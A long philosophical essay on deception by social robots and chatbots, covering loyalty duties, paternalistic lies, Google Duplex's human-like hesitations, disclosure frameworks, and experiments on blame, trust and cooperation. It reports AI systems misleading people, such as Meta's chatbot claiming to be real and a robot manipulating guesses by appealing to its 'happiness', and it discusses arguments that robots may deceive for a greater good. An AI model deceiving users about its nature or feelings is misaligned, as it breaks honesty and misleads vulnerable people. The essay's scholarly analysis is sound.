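Betrayal does not seem to require a real friendship. Suppose a man courts a widow he does not love, only to get her savings. She could reasonably say that he betrayed her, because he encouraged her to rely on him as someone who loved her. A company that sells a "friend" encourages the same kind of reliance. The duty of loyalty can therefore hold without Danaher's theory of robot feelings, although it then clearly belongs to the company and not to the robot.

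It is less clear which products the duty covers. Danaher includes robots that function as companions in practice, even if nobody designed or marketed them that way. A company could then owe duties of friendship for a product such as tax software because a few customers had become attached to it. A fairer rule would be that the duty begins when the company knows that many customers treat the product as a friend and continues to profit from it.

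Loyalty to users may also lower the standard for treating everyone else. Danaher expects loyal robots to deceive outsiders on their users' behalf, as a father might hide his son's petty vandalism. The salon employee who answered Google Duplex's call was such an outsider, so a duty of loyalty to the program's user would not have protected her.

Danaher also considers the law on fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, who must be loyal to their clients without being their friends. This comparison avoids the dispute about robot friendship, but he points out that fiduciary law now covers only a narrow range of professional relationships. Both comparisons lead to a higher standard than the one for shopkeepers, but not a higher one than that for human friends or lawyers, who already have these duties.

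### Deception for the user's good

In most other cases, Danaher sees no reason for a special standard. He would apply ordinary human rules to external state deception, except where it undermines a close relationship, as constant bad advice from a companion might. These rules can favour developers because they sometimes permit lying. People who lied to the Nazi authorities about Jews hiding in their basements were heroes, and Danaher finds it plausible to expect an ethical robot to do the same.

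Isaac and Bridewell, whose work on conversational norms Danaher adapted, go further and argue that robots need to be able to deceive. In their view, a more important norm may override the norm of honesty. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), an experimental study, gives the example of someone who praises a depressed friend's new haircut to support him. Isaac and Bridewell would let robots deceive people whenever this serves a greater good, such as fitting smoothly into human society.

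Several roboticists and ethicists also accept some deception. Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin have worked on making robots able to deceive, and Arkin and colleagues suggest that a deceptive robot might be better at getting a patient with Alzheimer's disease to accept treatment. Matthias also thinks it is acceptable for robots in health care to deceive patients under certain conditions. Robert Sparrow, by contrast, holds that people who imagine a relationship with a robot violate a duty to see the world as it is, and that it is unethical to design robots that encourage this. His view seems too strict for dementia care, where a false belief may relieve severe distress and the person may no longer be able to retain the truth.

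In *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin defines deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". This definition is hard to apply to deception in the treatment of an Alzheimer's patient, because the patient is the one who should benefit. If the care home also saves money because calm patients need fewer staff, the definition fits better and the deception is harder to defend. Before accepting that a deception is for the patient's good, we would want to know whether the home would still use it if it cost money.

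Comparing a chatbot's flattery to a white lie between friends does less to excuse developers than it seems to. Someone who flatters a depressed friend knows him, can see how he reacts, and can be more honest later, whereas a developer has to decide in advance whether a chatbot will flatter people the developer will never meet. Sætra also points out that if he always tells his partner that an outfit looks good, his partner can no longer rely on his opinion of outfits. Likewise, a chatbot that praises every poem cannot help anyone find out whether a poem is good.

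Helping a robot fit in socially is a weaker justification for deception than a patient's health, because the company that sells the robot profits when it fits in. Danaher himself remarks that we may want to reconsider whether to build robots for this purpose.

Tarsney would forbid even some deceptions that help the user. For example, an assistant might get its users to exercise more by exaggerating the short-term health benefits. Tarsney objects to developers or regulators deciding what is good for users, just as he objects to their deciding which beliefs are rational. A doctor who exaggerates is also paternalistic, but doctors exaggerate different things, and a patient can get a second opinion. One popular assistant could influence millions of people in the same direction.

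### Who has to prove that a product is harmless

Companies will tend to believe that their own deceptions are harmless, so it matters who has to provide the evidence. Sharkey and Sharkey would put the burden of proof on manufacturers and sellers of robots, as in the pharmaceutical industry. These companies would have to show that a product does not cause psychological harm or infringe human rights. Uses that involve babies, young children or vulnerable older people would be prohibited until the company produced convincing evidence of benefit.

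Sharkey and Sharkey also support a quality mark for robots that pass a set of ethical checks. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics had run a pilot project for such a mark, based on eight principles including privacy, transparency and well-being, and they suggest adding the risks of deception. They also propose a law to stop robots that pose as friends from using personal data to manipulate people into buying things. This law would enforce part of what Danaher means by loyalty.

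Most toy manufacturers do not have to prove that loving their products won't harm children. Sharkey and Sharkey think that connected toys are different from teddy bears, because a company can share what a child tells the toy or use that information to influence what she buys, and she may not know this. This is a good reason for a higher standard, although it concerns what the company does with the child's trust more than the toy's human-like features.

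Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that it would be unethical to leave babies with robots for long periods to see whether it harmed them, so a manufacturer of robot nannies could never run the kind of trial used for drugs to get the prohibition lifted. They might welcome this result, but the ban would then be permanent and would have to be justified as such. The proposal is more practical for robots like Paro, which researchers have already tested in randomised trials with older people. It would also be difficult to apply to chatbots, because a drug stays the same after its trial, whereas a developer may update a chatbot every few months, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

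Babel and colleagues ask developers for a justification instead of proof. They complain that designers often treat human-likeness as a "nice to have" feature and commit a "sin of omission" by ignoring its effects. Their framework has four levels:

- **Level 0:** the system makes no claim to be human-like.
- **Level 1:** it has human-like features but makes clear that it is a machine.
- **Level 2:** it implies that it has aims of its own and does not correct users who believe this.
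- **Level 3:** it claims to have feelings, beliefs or a lasting self.

They recommend Level 1 for most products. Level 2 needs a strong reason, such as helping people to exercise. At that level, a coaching program might be allowed to say "I believe in you!" They would allow Level 3 only in rare cases, such as telling a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die".

At every level, Babel and colleagues also require explicit consent from the user or a guardian. They suggest discussing the system's aims, permitted methods and risks beforehand, instead of using a clause in a user agreement. This is a much higher standard than people apply to one another. A crisis line volunteer who told a caller "I'd miss you" might be exaggerating, but nobody would expect them to ask permission first.

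The requirement is hardest to meet where deception would be most useful. A suicidal person cannot wait for a conversation about risks, and someone who remembers agreeing to hear false statements has less reason to believe them. A guardian's consent avoids this problem, but the guardian is not the person who would be deceived. With children, someone also has to decide when and how to tell them that the system is not a person, a difficulty Babel and colleagues call the "Santa Claus AI". Even so, requiring developers to write down a reason for each human-like feature would at least make them consider its effects.

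### Whom people blame

Sharkey and Sharkey, Sætra and Grodzinsky and colleagues all blame people rather than the machine for deception, but the public may not do the same. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, recruited 399 people in the United States online and analysed answers from the 333 who met his criteria. Each read a story about a hotel receptionist called Ken, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want visitors, so he tells the guest she is not in the hotel. In some versions, she has in fact just gone out.

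When Ken's statement was false, 92% of participants said that he had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. On a scale from 1 to 7, they also blamed the robot about as much as the human. Kneer worries that if robots attract blame, people who use them for deceptive marketing or political smears may seem less blameworthy than they are. His experiment could not test this because the story mentioned no developer, but he reports that other experiments he ran with a colleague found such an effect.

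A company might then have less to fear from deceiving people through a machine, and might also find it easier. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* suggests that many people avoid profitable dishonesty because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that delegating the task to a machine weakens this restraint. One of its examples is a ride-sharing algorithm, set to maximise profit, that prompted drivers to relocate in order to create artificial surge pricing. A manager who sets only a profit goal may never have to think about how the machine meets it.

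The 498 participants in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* were asked directly about other deceivers. Each read one of three stories, based on Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception. In one, a robot carer lies to an elderly woman about her dead husband. In another, a housekeeping robot in a rental home secretly records the guests. In the third, a shop robot expresses pain while moving a heavy object with a human colleague. The table's figures for approval and deceptiveness are averages.

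| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Participants who named no deceiver except the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 22.7 | 62.4 | 78.6% |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 19.9% |
| Expression of pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75.3% |

Participants on average approved of the lie to Maria, and those who justified it mostly said it prevented harm or spared her feelings. This fits Isaac and Bridewell's view that a more important norm can override honesty. The strong disapproval of secret recording fits Danaher's view that concealment is the most serious kind of robotic deception. However, the study used only one story for each kind of deception, and the lie to Maria was the only deception meant to protect the person deceived. If the robot had lied to sell her something, participants would probably have approved much less. The study therefore cannot show whether participants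 were reacting to what the deception was about or to whom it served.

In the story about secret recording, 111 participants named the owner or manager of the property as another deceiver, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. This also makes it easy to misread the study's abstract, according to which participants saw the recording as stemming more from "the designers" than from the robot. (The discussion in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* also says that 85% of this group named someone other than the robot, although the study's own counts come to about 80%.) More people mentioned a programmer or developer in the other stories, 36 for the lie to Maria and 21 for the expression of pain, but most participants in those groups named only the robot. Neither this study nor Kneer's gives much reason to think people already hold developers to a higher standard.

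A larger survey would not settle whether developers should be held to a higher ethical standard. Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people think it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person for the good of four. Danaher replies that such studies describe people's attitudes without showing what those attitudes ought to be, and that emergencies of this kind may reveal little about artificial companions.

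Kneer's results show why this distinction matters. His participants blamed Ken less when the manager happened to be out, although Ken had said the same thing for the same reason and was just lucky that it was true. Anyone who thinks luck should not affect blame will conclude that the participants were mistaken, regardless of how many there were.

People can also blame only those they know about. In the recording story, the property's owner was the obvious person to blame. A real chatbot's user may never learn who chose its voice or what the company learned from testing it. If she blames the chatbot, the company has less reason to change it, however much of the blame the company deserves.

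## Whether saying that a system is not human avoids deception

A company that wants to avoid the charge of deception can tell users that its chatbot is a machine. Papagni and Koeszegi (2021) argue that telling users this makes most human-like behaviour ethical. They say developers may, and often should, build agents that behave as if they had intentions, provided that users know what the agents are before they start interacting with them. They hold designers, not users, responsible for making sure that users know.

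### Telling users beforehand

Papagni and Koeszegi start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remarks on chess computers. A player cannot predict such a computer's next move from its physics or its program, because both are too complicated. It works better to treat the computer as an intelligent opponent and assume that it will choose the most rational move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Papagni and Koeszegi do not rely on his wider theory of the mind, but they think that ordinary people have no other practical way to understand complex agents. A player can use the thought "it wants my queen" to predict the computer's move without believing that it wants anything.

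If this is right, human-like cues often help people to understand an agent without giving them false beliefs. But the argument applies only to people who know that they are dealing with a machine. Anyone else believes that the machine is a person, rather than treating it as if it were one.

This is why the timing of disclosure matters. Coeckelbergh compares designers to stage magicians and holds them responsible for eventually revealing the trick. Papagni and Koeszegi want them to reveal it beforehand, so that users can decide whether to play along. They compare two programs that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. One posted on the discussion site Reddit under an ordinary username and joined conversations on sensitive subjects, including suicide, and almost nobody noticed that it was a program. The other, Philosopher AI, was openly a program, and people enjoyed asking it questions,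 including some about its own nature. If anyone confided in the Reddit program, a later announcement would come too late for them to decide whether to confide in a machine.

Papagni and Koeszegi also argue that people react badly when an illusion breaks. They cite research in which people saw a very lifelike android, expected it to move like a human, and felt uneasy when it didn't. They think other studies of a similar android had different results because the participants already knew it was artificial. The comparison is weak, because the first group saw only pictures or videos, while the second met the android in person. Unease is also a poor guide to deception, because an agent that nobody recognized as artificial would deceive everyone without causing any unease.

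Even Papagni and Koeszegi do not claim that disclosure excuses everything. They leave open whether an agent should say "I care" or talk about love, and they doubt that people need such language to understand its behaviour. Their argument therefore gives much stronger support to a booking program that hesitates than to a companion program that declares affection.

### Google Duplex

Google's booking program Duplex is one of their examples. They object to its failure to say what it was, but not to its hesitations. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci also objected to the hesitations. Fortune (2018) quotes her as saying that Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" "to deceive the human on the other end".

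Two days after the demonstration, Google promised that the program would identify itself. Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service* describes a later test in which a journalist answered the phone at a Thai restaurant in Manhattan. The caller introduced itself as an automated Google service and said it would record the conversation. When the journalist said that its voice sounded a little weird and asked whether it was a human or a computer, it repeated that it was automated, and the booking went ahead.

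The announcement corrected the belief that the caller was human, but it does less to correct several other beliefs that someone who answers such a call may form.

| What the listener might believe | Whether it was true in 2018 | Effect of hearing "this is an automated service" |
|---|---|---|
| The caller is human | No | Corrects the belief |
| It hesitates because it is thinking | Sometimes, in a loose sense | Leaves the question open |
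| It understands what I say | Only within a few narrow tasks | May lower expectations, but does not state the limits |
| It serves only the customer's interests | No, Google's too | None, unless it also names Google |
| Nobody is recording the call | Not if Google was recording it | None without a separate notice |
| No human is listening | Not always | May encourage the belief |

Leviathan and Matias (2018) explain in *Google Duplex*, the company's announcement of the program, that "hmm" and "uh" let it signal that it was still processing. When someone said "hello?" and expected an instant answer, the program sometimes used a faster but less reliable method, and usually replied more hesitantly. A person who had not quite understood would do the same, so the listener could learn something true from these hesitations. But the program also hesitated when it was joining very different units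 of sound. The engineers sometimes delayed its reply to a complicated sentence because this felt more natural, and a listener who took such a delay for thought would be mistaken.

A Duplex call could benefit others besides the customer. For instance, Duplex could ask a business for its holiday opening hours, which Google would then publish. "I'm calling for a client" therefore does not fully describe whom the call is for, although the practice is hardly sinister and businesses may welcome it.

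Undisclosed recording is a more serious matter. Google said that it would follow state law. Because some states require only one party to consent, Popular Science concluded that Duplex could record some calls without saying so. BloombergQuint's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded* also reported that people would hear a warning only in certain jurisdictions. Elsewhere, an employee might know that she was talking to a machine but not that it was recording her. Danaher considers this sort of concealment worse than a misleading display of human traits, although much of the criticism was about Duplex's humanlike hesitations.

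Someone told that a Duplex call was automated could reasonably have concluded that no human was listening, and spoken more freely. That belief may have been false. According to Popular Science, Duplex completed about four calls in five by itself, and human operators could take over when it failed. Operators also monitored calls while the program was learning a new kind of task.

Under the effect-based definition, Duplex deceived the salon employee in the original demonstration if the recording was genuine, since according to Scientific American she had no idea that she was speaking with an AI. An employee who hears and believes the later announcement is not deceived about that. But if the natural flow of the call leads her to think that the program can deal with any question she asks, she is deceived about what it understands. If she misses the opening sentence because she is serving a customer,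 the announcement does not prevent her from mistaking the program for a person.

Under the intentional definition, whether the hesitations were deceptive depends on what Google meant them to do. Leviathan and Matias write that Google wanted the conversation to be comfortable, and that people in its user studies found the hesitations familiar and natural. Scott Huffman, a Google vice-president, told reporters, "We're not trying to impersonate people with this." Google kept the hesitations after it added the announcement, which gives his statement some support, because the hesitations could hardly make people think the caller was human once it had said that it wasn't. This support is limited because what Google did after the criticism does not show what it had planned before. On the day of the demonstration, Leviathan and Matias called transparency a key part of the service, but by this they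 meant being clear about why the program was calling, not about what it was.

If Google wanted people to think the caller was human, the announcement made the attempt to deceive them fail. Otherwise, there was no intentional deception to remove. An announcement would not clear a company that still hoped people would think the caller was human, for example one that played the announcement quickly and quietly because it expected people to miss it.

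### What "I am a bot" leaves uncorrected

Judith Donath, who writes about technology and social life, points out that even the sentence "I am a bot" implies a speaker with a self. A program that uses "I" to deny being human therefore still implies that it has a self. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) lists first-person self-references among the cues that can invite users to see a chatbot as a social counterpart, not just a tool.

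Developers can avoid the word "I" in the disclosure itself, as Duplex did in a video Google released when it said "this automated call will be recorded". Avoiding it in the conversation that follows is harder. Still, the word is weak evidence of deception. Nobody thinks a vending machine has a self because someone has taped a note to it that reads "I'm out of order". A chatbot that uses "I" in every reply for two years may have more effect than the note, but only evidence about its users could show whether they come to believe it has a self.

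In *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, Marchegiani (2024) discusses the social norms that people apply to machines. In her example, a woman called Smith reports a spam post through a website's help chat, not knowing that a program is answering. Smith is polite and patient because she does not want to hurt anyone's feelings, and she answers questions about how she uses the site. People often share information like this because they expect a human listener to forget the details and use some judgement about the rest.

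Marchegiani argues that Smith's mistake undermines her autonomy, meaning her ability to act according to her values. She offers two tests of whether a false belief does this:

- **Intention test:** the person needs an accurate belief about the matter for her choice to fit her intention. Someone who wants to go to Oxford and boards a train to Cambridge by mistake fails to do what she intended.
- **Materiality test:** a reasonable person in her position would take the matter into account when deciding. Marchegiani adapts this from a British court ruling on what doctors have to tell patients.

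Smith's belief that she was talking to a human meets both tests. She was polite to spare someone's feelings, but there was nobody to hurt. A reasonable person would also want to know what was collecting their answers.

These arguments are about users who have not been told that the system is not human. But according to Babel and colleagues, Marchegiani has since argued that people may misapply social norms even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. The same two tests help to show when this matters. If Smith knows that a program is answering and types "please" out of habit, she believes nothing false and loses almost nothing. But she might also assume that the program will forget what she tells it, when the company keeps every word. A reasonable person would take the company's record-keeping into account, and "I am a bot" does not correct her mistake. Marchegiani's objection to relying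 on disclosure is therefore strong when a norm depends on a belief about the listener, and weak when the norm is only a matter of manners.

Babel and colleagues count even openly disclosed human-likeness, Level 1 of their framework, as deception, on the grounds that a human face on something that isn't human "shows the false". They sum up the message of a Level 1 agent as "I am a machine, but you may believe whatever you like." They note that designers may still benefit from the human-like features, because people behave more positively towards such machines even when it is clear that they are machines. They nevertheless want Level 1 to be the norm for most products because it is transparent.

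Someone who talks to a robot with a face while knowing that it is a robot does not seem to be deceived under either the intentional or the effect-based definition, because both require somebody to believe something false. The same is true of a visitor who admires the face of a marble statue. Babel and colleagues reach a different verdict because they classify agents by what the agents claim, not by what users believe. Under their classification, a robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" is at Level 3, the most deceptive, even if its owner does not believe it. If it adds that it was joking and cannot love things, it returns to Level 1.

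The framework is more useful as a list of signals that developers should have to justify. It also highlights a tension in Level 1 products. The developer adds a human face because people respond to it, and a disclaimer so that they will not take the face too seriously. If the face has its full effect despite the disclaimer, the developer has some reason to doubt that the disclaimer has much effect.

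### Constant reminders

Users can forget a statement that an agent is not human, and the agent can contradict it. Meta displayed a notice that the messages from its chatbot Big sis Billie were generated by AI, but the notice had scrolled off the screen after a few texts, and the chatbot then claimed to be real. In 2011 Matthias Scheutz, who was concerned about one-sided emotional bonds between people and robots, suggested a law requiring a robot to remind its user continuously that it is only a machine and has no emotions.

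Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that reminders of this kind would be effective. They think people might become attached to the robot anyway, and that the reminders might spoil the comfort some people get from a therapeutic robot pet. Experiments can test both predictions. Reminders could fail to prevent attachment and still spoil comfort, because different people could react differently, and the same person could stay attached to a robot but enjoy it less.

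Neither prediction shows that reminders fail to prevent deception. Someone who is fond of a robot but knows that it is a machine does not hold a false belief about what it is. If reminders did spoil a patient's comfort, the comfort may have depended on a false belief, in which case the reminders corrected a deception. The reminders may also just have been annoying. Most people would enjoy a novel less if every page reminded them that the hero did not exist, even though they already knew this.

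Babel and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the product. A scheduling assistant can be just as useful if it keeps saying it is a machine, but this is less clear for a robot teacher or a therapeutic companion. Systems could also remind users when they need it instead of continuously. Thongbue Wongbandue asked Billie several times whether it was real. A truthful answer each time would have helped him more than a line of small type under every message, because he was looking for the answer then.

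Scheutz was also worried that a company could exploit people's bonds with robots to sell them its products. His reminders would not deal with this, because a user may know that her companion program is a machine without emotions and still not know that its maker chose its recommendations.

### Knowing, feeling and acting

People often react in ways that do not fit what they know. A visitor's knees may shake on a glass floor at the top of a tower even when she is sure it will hold her. Kara, in a post for the Technical University of Munich, observes that adults apologise to robot vacuum cleaners and insult cupboards after hitting their heads on them.

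It is a mistake to call such reactions false beliefs. A belief usually affects what a person sincerely says, what she infers and how she acts when something is at stake. The visitor on the glass floor will tell her children that it is safe and let them walk across. Similarly, someone who says goodnight to a voice assistant does not normally arrange company for it when she goes away. If she cancelled a holiday so that her companion program would not be lonely, that would be much better evidence that she believed it could be.

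Some reactions are closer to make-believe than to reflex. Neuroscience News quotes a researcher, Dr Roberts, who thinks that we enjoy interacting with imaginary AI characters and make-believe that they are likeable companions, while knowing that little is at stake morally. He compares them with fiction, but sees a danger that fiction does not usually pose, because chatbots talk about the news and real life, and a friendly character may persuade people of things that are false. A user could therefore know that the character is a program and still be misled about the world because it was so pleasant, so telling her that it is a program would not help.

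A third possibility is that people know the system is not human but stop thinking about it. After an hour of absorbing conversation, a user might describe her debts in a way she never would if somebody had just asked her who would read the message. She could answer that question correctly at once, so it is odd to say that she believes a human is listening, but her knowledge has practically no effect on what she writes. Reminders make most sense for people like her, since they only have to bring back something she already knows.

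Developers can exploit automatic reactions without deceiving anyone. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small humanoid robot called NAO tried to influence people's guesses about how many jelly beans were in a jar. In one condition, NAO told them what its computer vision system had counted. In another, it said it would be happy if they used its guess, which influenced them significantly more. The participants could see that NAO was a robot. Some may have believed that it could be happy, in which case the remark deceived them if it was false. Others may have complied automatically, as people laugh when others are laughing.

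For the second group, the objection should be manipulation, not deception. The appeal to the robot's happiness affected what they did without giving them a good reason to think that its guess was right. Disclosure is a poor remedy because it works by correcting beliefs, and these people's beliefs were correct. The developer would have to change the appeal itself. Full disclosure therefore does not show that a product treats people well.

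### What a fuller disclosure would have to say

The materiality test suggests what developers should tell people besides the fact that a system isn't human. They should include whatever a reasonable person in the user's position would take into account. For a companion program, the disclosure might read as follows:

> This is a computer program. We trained it to write warmly, so its warmth is not good evidence that it feels anything. It can be wrong, and it cannot see you or call for help. We keep a record of what you write. We earn more if you keep subscribing, and we tested which replies kept people talking.

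The sentence about warmth deliberately differs from Scheutz's reminder that a robot has no emotions. Some philosophers think that machines could have feelings, so a company that confidently denied this might be claiming more than it knows. But the company knows how it trained the program, and that training is the main reason a user should not treat "I missed you" as she would if a friend said it.

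Users also need to know a system's limits, because they cannot infer them from the label "AI". One user may take it to mean that the program knows everything, and another that it is no better than an automatic telephone menu. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* examines how people attribute social roles to chatbots that the technology does not justify. Someone who knows that she is writing to a program may still treat it as her therapist and expect it to notice when she is in danger. To correct this, the developer would have to tell her what the program does when a user is in danger, which is much more specific than saying that it is not a person.

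The statement about interests is probably the hardest to get from a company, because it would be embarrassing to publish. A company that never asked why users like its chatbot could also truthfully leave out the reason, so fuller disclosure would have to require companies to find out. The statement would also be of limited use to the user, who may learn that the program's maker wants her to keep talking but be unable to tell which replies serve that purpose.

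Few people will read a long disclosure, so developers could give each piece of information when it becomes relevant, for example by mentioning records before asking about someone's health. They would also need to make the rest of the product consistent with what they disclose. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) finds that the way a system is described changes the mental capacities people think it has. If an advertisement promises "a friend who really gets you" and the settings page explains that the program may not understand anything, the company cannot fairly claim to have told its customers the truth, because the two messages conflict and it has put more effort into the advertisement.

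### Young children and people with dementia

Disclosure relies on people understanding a statement, remembering it and drawing the right conclusions from it. Young children may manage only part of this. *Theory of AI Mind* used a variant of a classic false-belief task to test what adults and children think two conversational devices know. Adults understood that two devices, unlike two people, may share the same "beliefs". Children aged three to eight treated the devices just like people. A six-year-old could therefore correctly say that the smart speaker in her bedroom is a machine, and still assume that if she tells it a secret, the speaker in the kitchen won't have access to it.

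Her parents can read the disclosure for her. This does not correct what she believes, but it lets them protect her by switching off the recording or keeping the device out of her bedroom. For children, the information about records and interests may be more useful than the statement that the system is not human, because parents can act on it even if the child doesn't understand it.

The same is true of many people with dementia, who also have difficulty remembering what they are told. Someone whose view of a robot cat changes from day to day, like the participant Wang and colleagues describe, could accept an explanation on Monday and need it again on Tuesday. If the explanation is upsetting, repeating it might cause distress each time without producing lasting knowledge.

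A developer could tell the care home everything about the robot without changing the resident's belief that it is alive. The resident would still be deceived under the effect-based definition. Under the intentional definition, the developer would have deceived her only if it had designed the robot to make people like her believe that it was alive. Staff who learned from the disclosure that the robot was not alive, but decided to maintain her belief for her comfort, might then be knowingly deceiving her themselves.

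A machine-like design can sometimes make it clear that an agent is not human when a statement cannot. Papagni and Koeszegi suggest giving agents machine-like traits and presenting their malfunctions as mechanical. Someone who forgets a nurse's explanation that the agent is a machine may still notice its synthetic voice each time she hears it. But this approach has limits, since some people with dementia have mistaken an ordinary doll for a baby, although it neither moved nor spoke.

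## What deception and disclosure do to users' trust

A synthetic voice that reminds someone with dementia that she is talking to a machine may also make her trust the machine less. Whether this is a loss depends on how much trust the machine deserves. People can trust an agent too much when they are deceived about it, and an honest label might make them trust it too little. Experiments show fairly clearly how people respond when they learn that a partner is a machine, but it is harder to tell whether that response is justified.

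### A developer's model of trust

In a 2011 paper, Grodzinsky and colleagues complained that researchers neglected developers, and proposed a model of trust based on object-oriented programming. In this style of programming, a general "superclass" defines features that more specific subclasses inherit and add to. A garage's software might have a superclass for vehicles, all of which have a registration number, and subclasses for lorries and motorcycles. In the model, trust in general is the superclass, and its subclasses separate face-to-face trust from "e-trust", which depends on digital media. The model also distinguishes between a person trusting an artificial agent, an agent trusting a person, and two agents trusting each other.

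In a summary of their model, Grodzinsky and colleagues called their goal modest. Other writers had used "trust", "e-trust" and "reliance" for different things, and the confusion made important questions harder to address. But the model also helps describe what goes wrong when a machine passes for a person. The salon employee who took Google Duplex for a human thought she was trusting a person, but she was trusting a program. She could reasonably expect that the call was to make an appointment whether the caller was a person or a program, but she could reasonably expect only a person to soon forget the details.

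### Whether enchantment warrants trust

Classifying kinds of trust does not establish when trust is warranted. In 2015, Grodzinsky and colleagues asked whether it is warranted when it comes from technological "enchantment". *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) cites a later study of enchantment as a design technique, which examines how designers cultivate a sense of magic or superhuman ability around AI systems. Their methods include metaphor, stage magic, opacity and myth, and exploit what users do not know about the systems.

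A feature that makes people trust an agent justifies that trust only if it gives some indication of how reliable the agent is. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested the effect of a voice on 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90. Participants used a simulated language model that either only displayed its answers or also spoke them, and it called itself either "I" or "the system". People who heard the answers rated the information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but only in one context. A voice does not make information more accurate, so at least one group must have misjudged it, though the experiment does not show which. If people were too sceptical of the silent version, the voice may have brought their ratings closer to the truth, but only by luck, because it would presumably have made wrong answers more convincing too.

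Many other experiments have had similar results. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments on text chatbots, pooled 142 papers with 41,642 participants. Human-like cues improved people's responses, including trust, rapport and behaviour, by 0.36 standard deviations on average. The effect is small, but it means developers can gain some trust without making an agent more trustworthy. That trust is unwarranted unless something else supports it, such as a record of correct answers.

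### How deception spoils people's judgement

For the philosopher Judith Simon, deception does harm by making people worse at judging who and what is trustworthy. In a post for the Blog of the APA, the American Philosophical Association, she argues that, with few exceptions, we are right to trust someone or something if and only if they are trustworthy. A deceived person may trust what she should distrust, or distrust what she should trust. Simon (2025), in *Generative AI, Quadruple Deception & Trust*, distinguishes four ways in which generative AI can deceive people:

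1. They may be wrong about whether they are dealing with a human, like a client who thinks that a chatbot is a human psychotherapist.
2. They may be wrong about what an AI system is capable of, and credit it with empathy or consciousness.
3. They may believe misleading content that somebody produced with AI, such as a deepfake or a scientific paper with invented references.
4. They may be wrong about what a familiar tool does after a company has built generative AI into it. Someone may think that a search tool has found an existing text when it has written a new one.

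A client who mistakes a chatbot for a psychotherapist will probably also assume that it understands her, and so believe what it tells her. She may also expect a therapist to have a certain attitude towards her. Simon thinks this attitude is crucial to most kinds of therapy, but a chatbot can only simulate it.

Simon uses a broad definition of deception that does not require intention, and she defends it by comparing deception with discrimination. A company can discriminate by treating a group worse on purpose, or by adopting a rule that happens to disadvantage the group. Victims suffer either way, and intention is difficult to prove in court. This is a good argument for holding developers responsible for unintended harm, but a weaker one for using the word "deception" for both intended and unintended cases, because lawyers have separate terms for the two kinds of discrimination.

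She also considers what happens when people learn that they have been talking to a chatbot. Ideally, they will trust it as much as its real capacities justify. But they may instead lose trust in the organisation that used it, or even in communication generally, if they feel they can no longer tell humans from machines.

### Cooperation games and sales calls

Psychologists and economists often use a game called the prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other chooses. A player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Over many rounds, cooperating can earn a player more than defecting, because each player can respond to what the other did earlier.

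In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of a game, 350 against another human and 348 against a program that learned as it played. The researchers correctly told about half of each group whether their partner was a human or a program, and told the rest the opposite. This separated the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of people's beliefs about what the partner was.

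People cooperated slightly more with the program (46%) than with humans (41%). But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, which cancelled the program's advantage. The researchers then told another 190 people that they were playing a bot, but that people do better if they treat it like a human. This advice made almost no difference, although people who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more.

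Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, found a much larger effect on sales. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a human or a chatbot. The customers were from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. A chatbot that did not disclose that it was a chatbot sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. For every 100 sales by the undisclosed chatbot, the disclosed one therefore made about 20, and inexperienced employees about 25.

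These figures also suggest that few customers recognised the undisclosed chatbot. If half had recognised it and reacted like those who heard the disclosure, it would have sold about 40% less. To match the proficient employees, it would then have had to be much better than them at selling to everyone else. However, short, scripted calls are an easy test and give little idea of how long a chatbot could pass for human in an open conversation.

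### Games with current language models

Both experiments are from 2019, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure did less damage with customers who had experience with AI, so the effect may have shrunk since.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points when both cooperated and 17 when both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. Suppose your partner will respond to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game. On average, you would then earn

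30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points

by always cooperating, but only

37 + (0.8 × 17) / (1 − 0.8) = 105 points

by always defecting. Cooperation is therefore in your interest if you expect this response, but it is risky with a partner who might defect first.

Without conversation, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to only 85%. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who did so with the AI, but this difference was marginally significant and had faded by the last three games. People showed no sign of cooperating less with a machine once they could talk to it. But nobody played against a human without chatting, so the experiment does not show whether people still cooperate less with machines when they can't talk to them. It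 also had no group that mistook the AI for a human.

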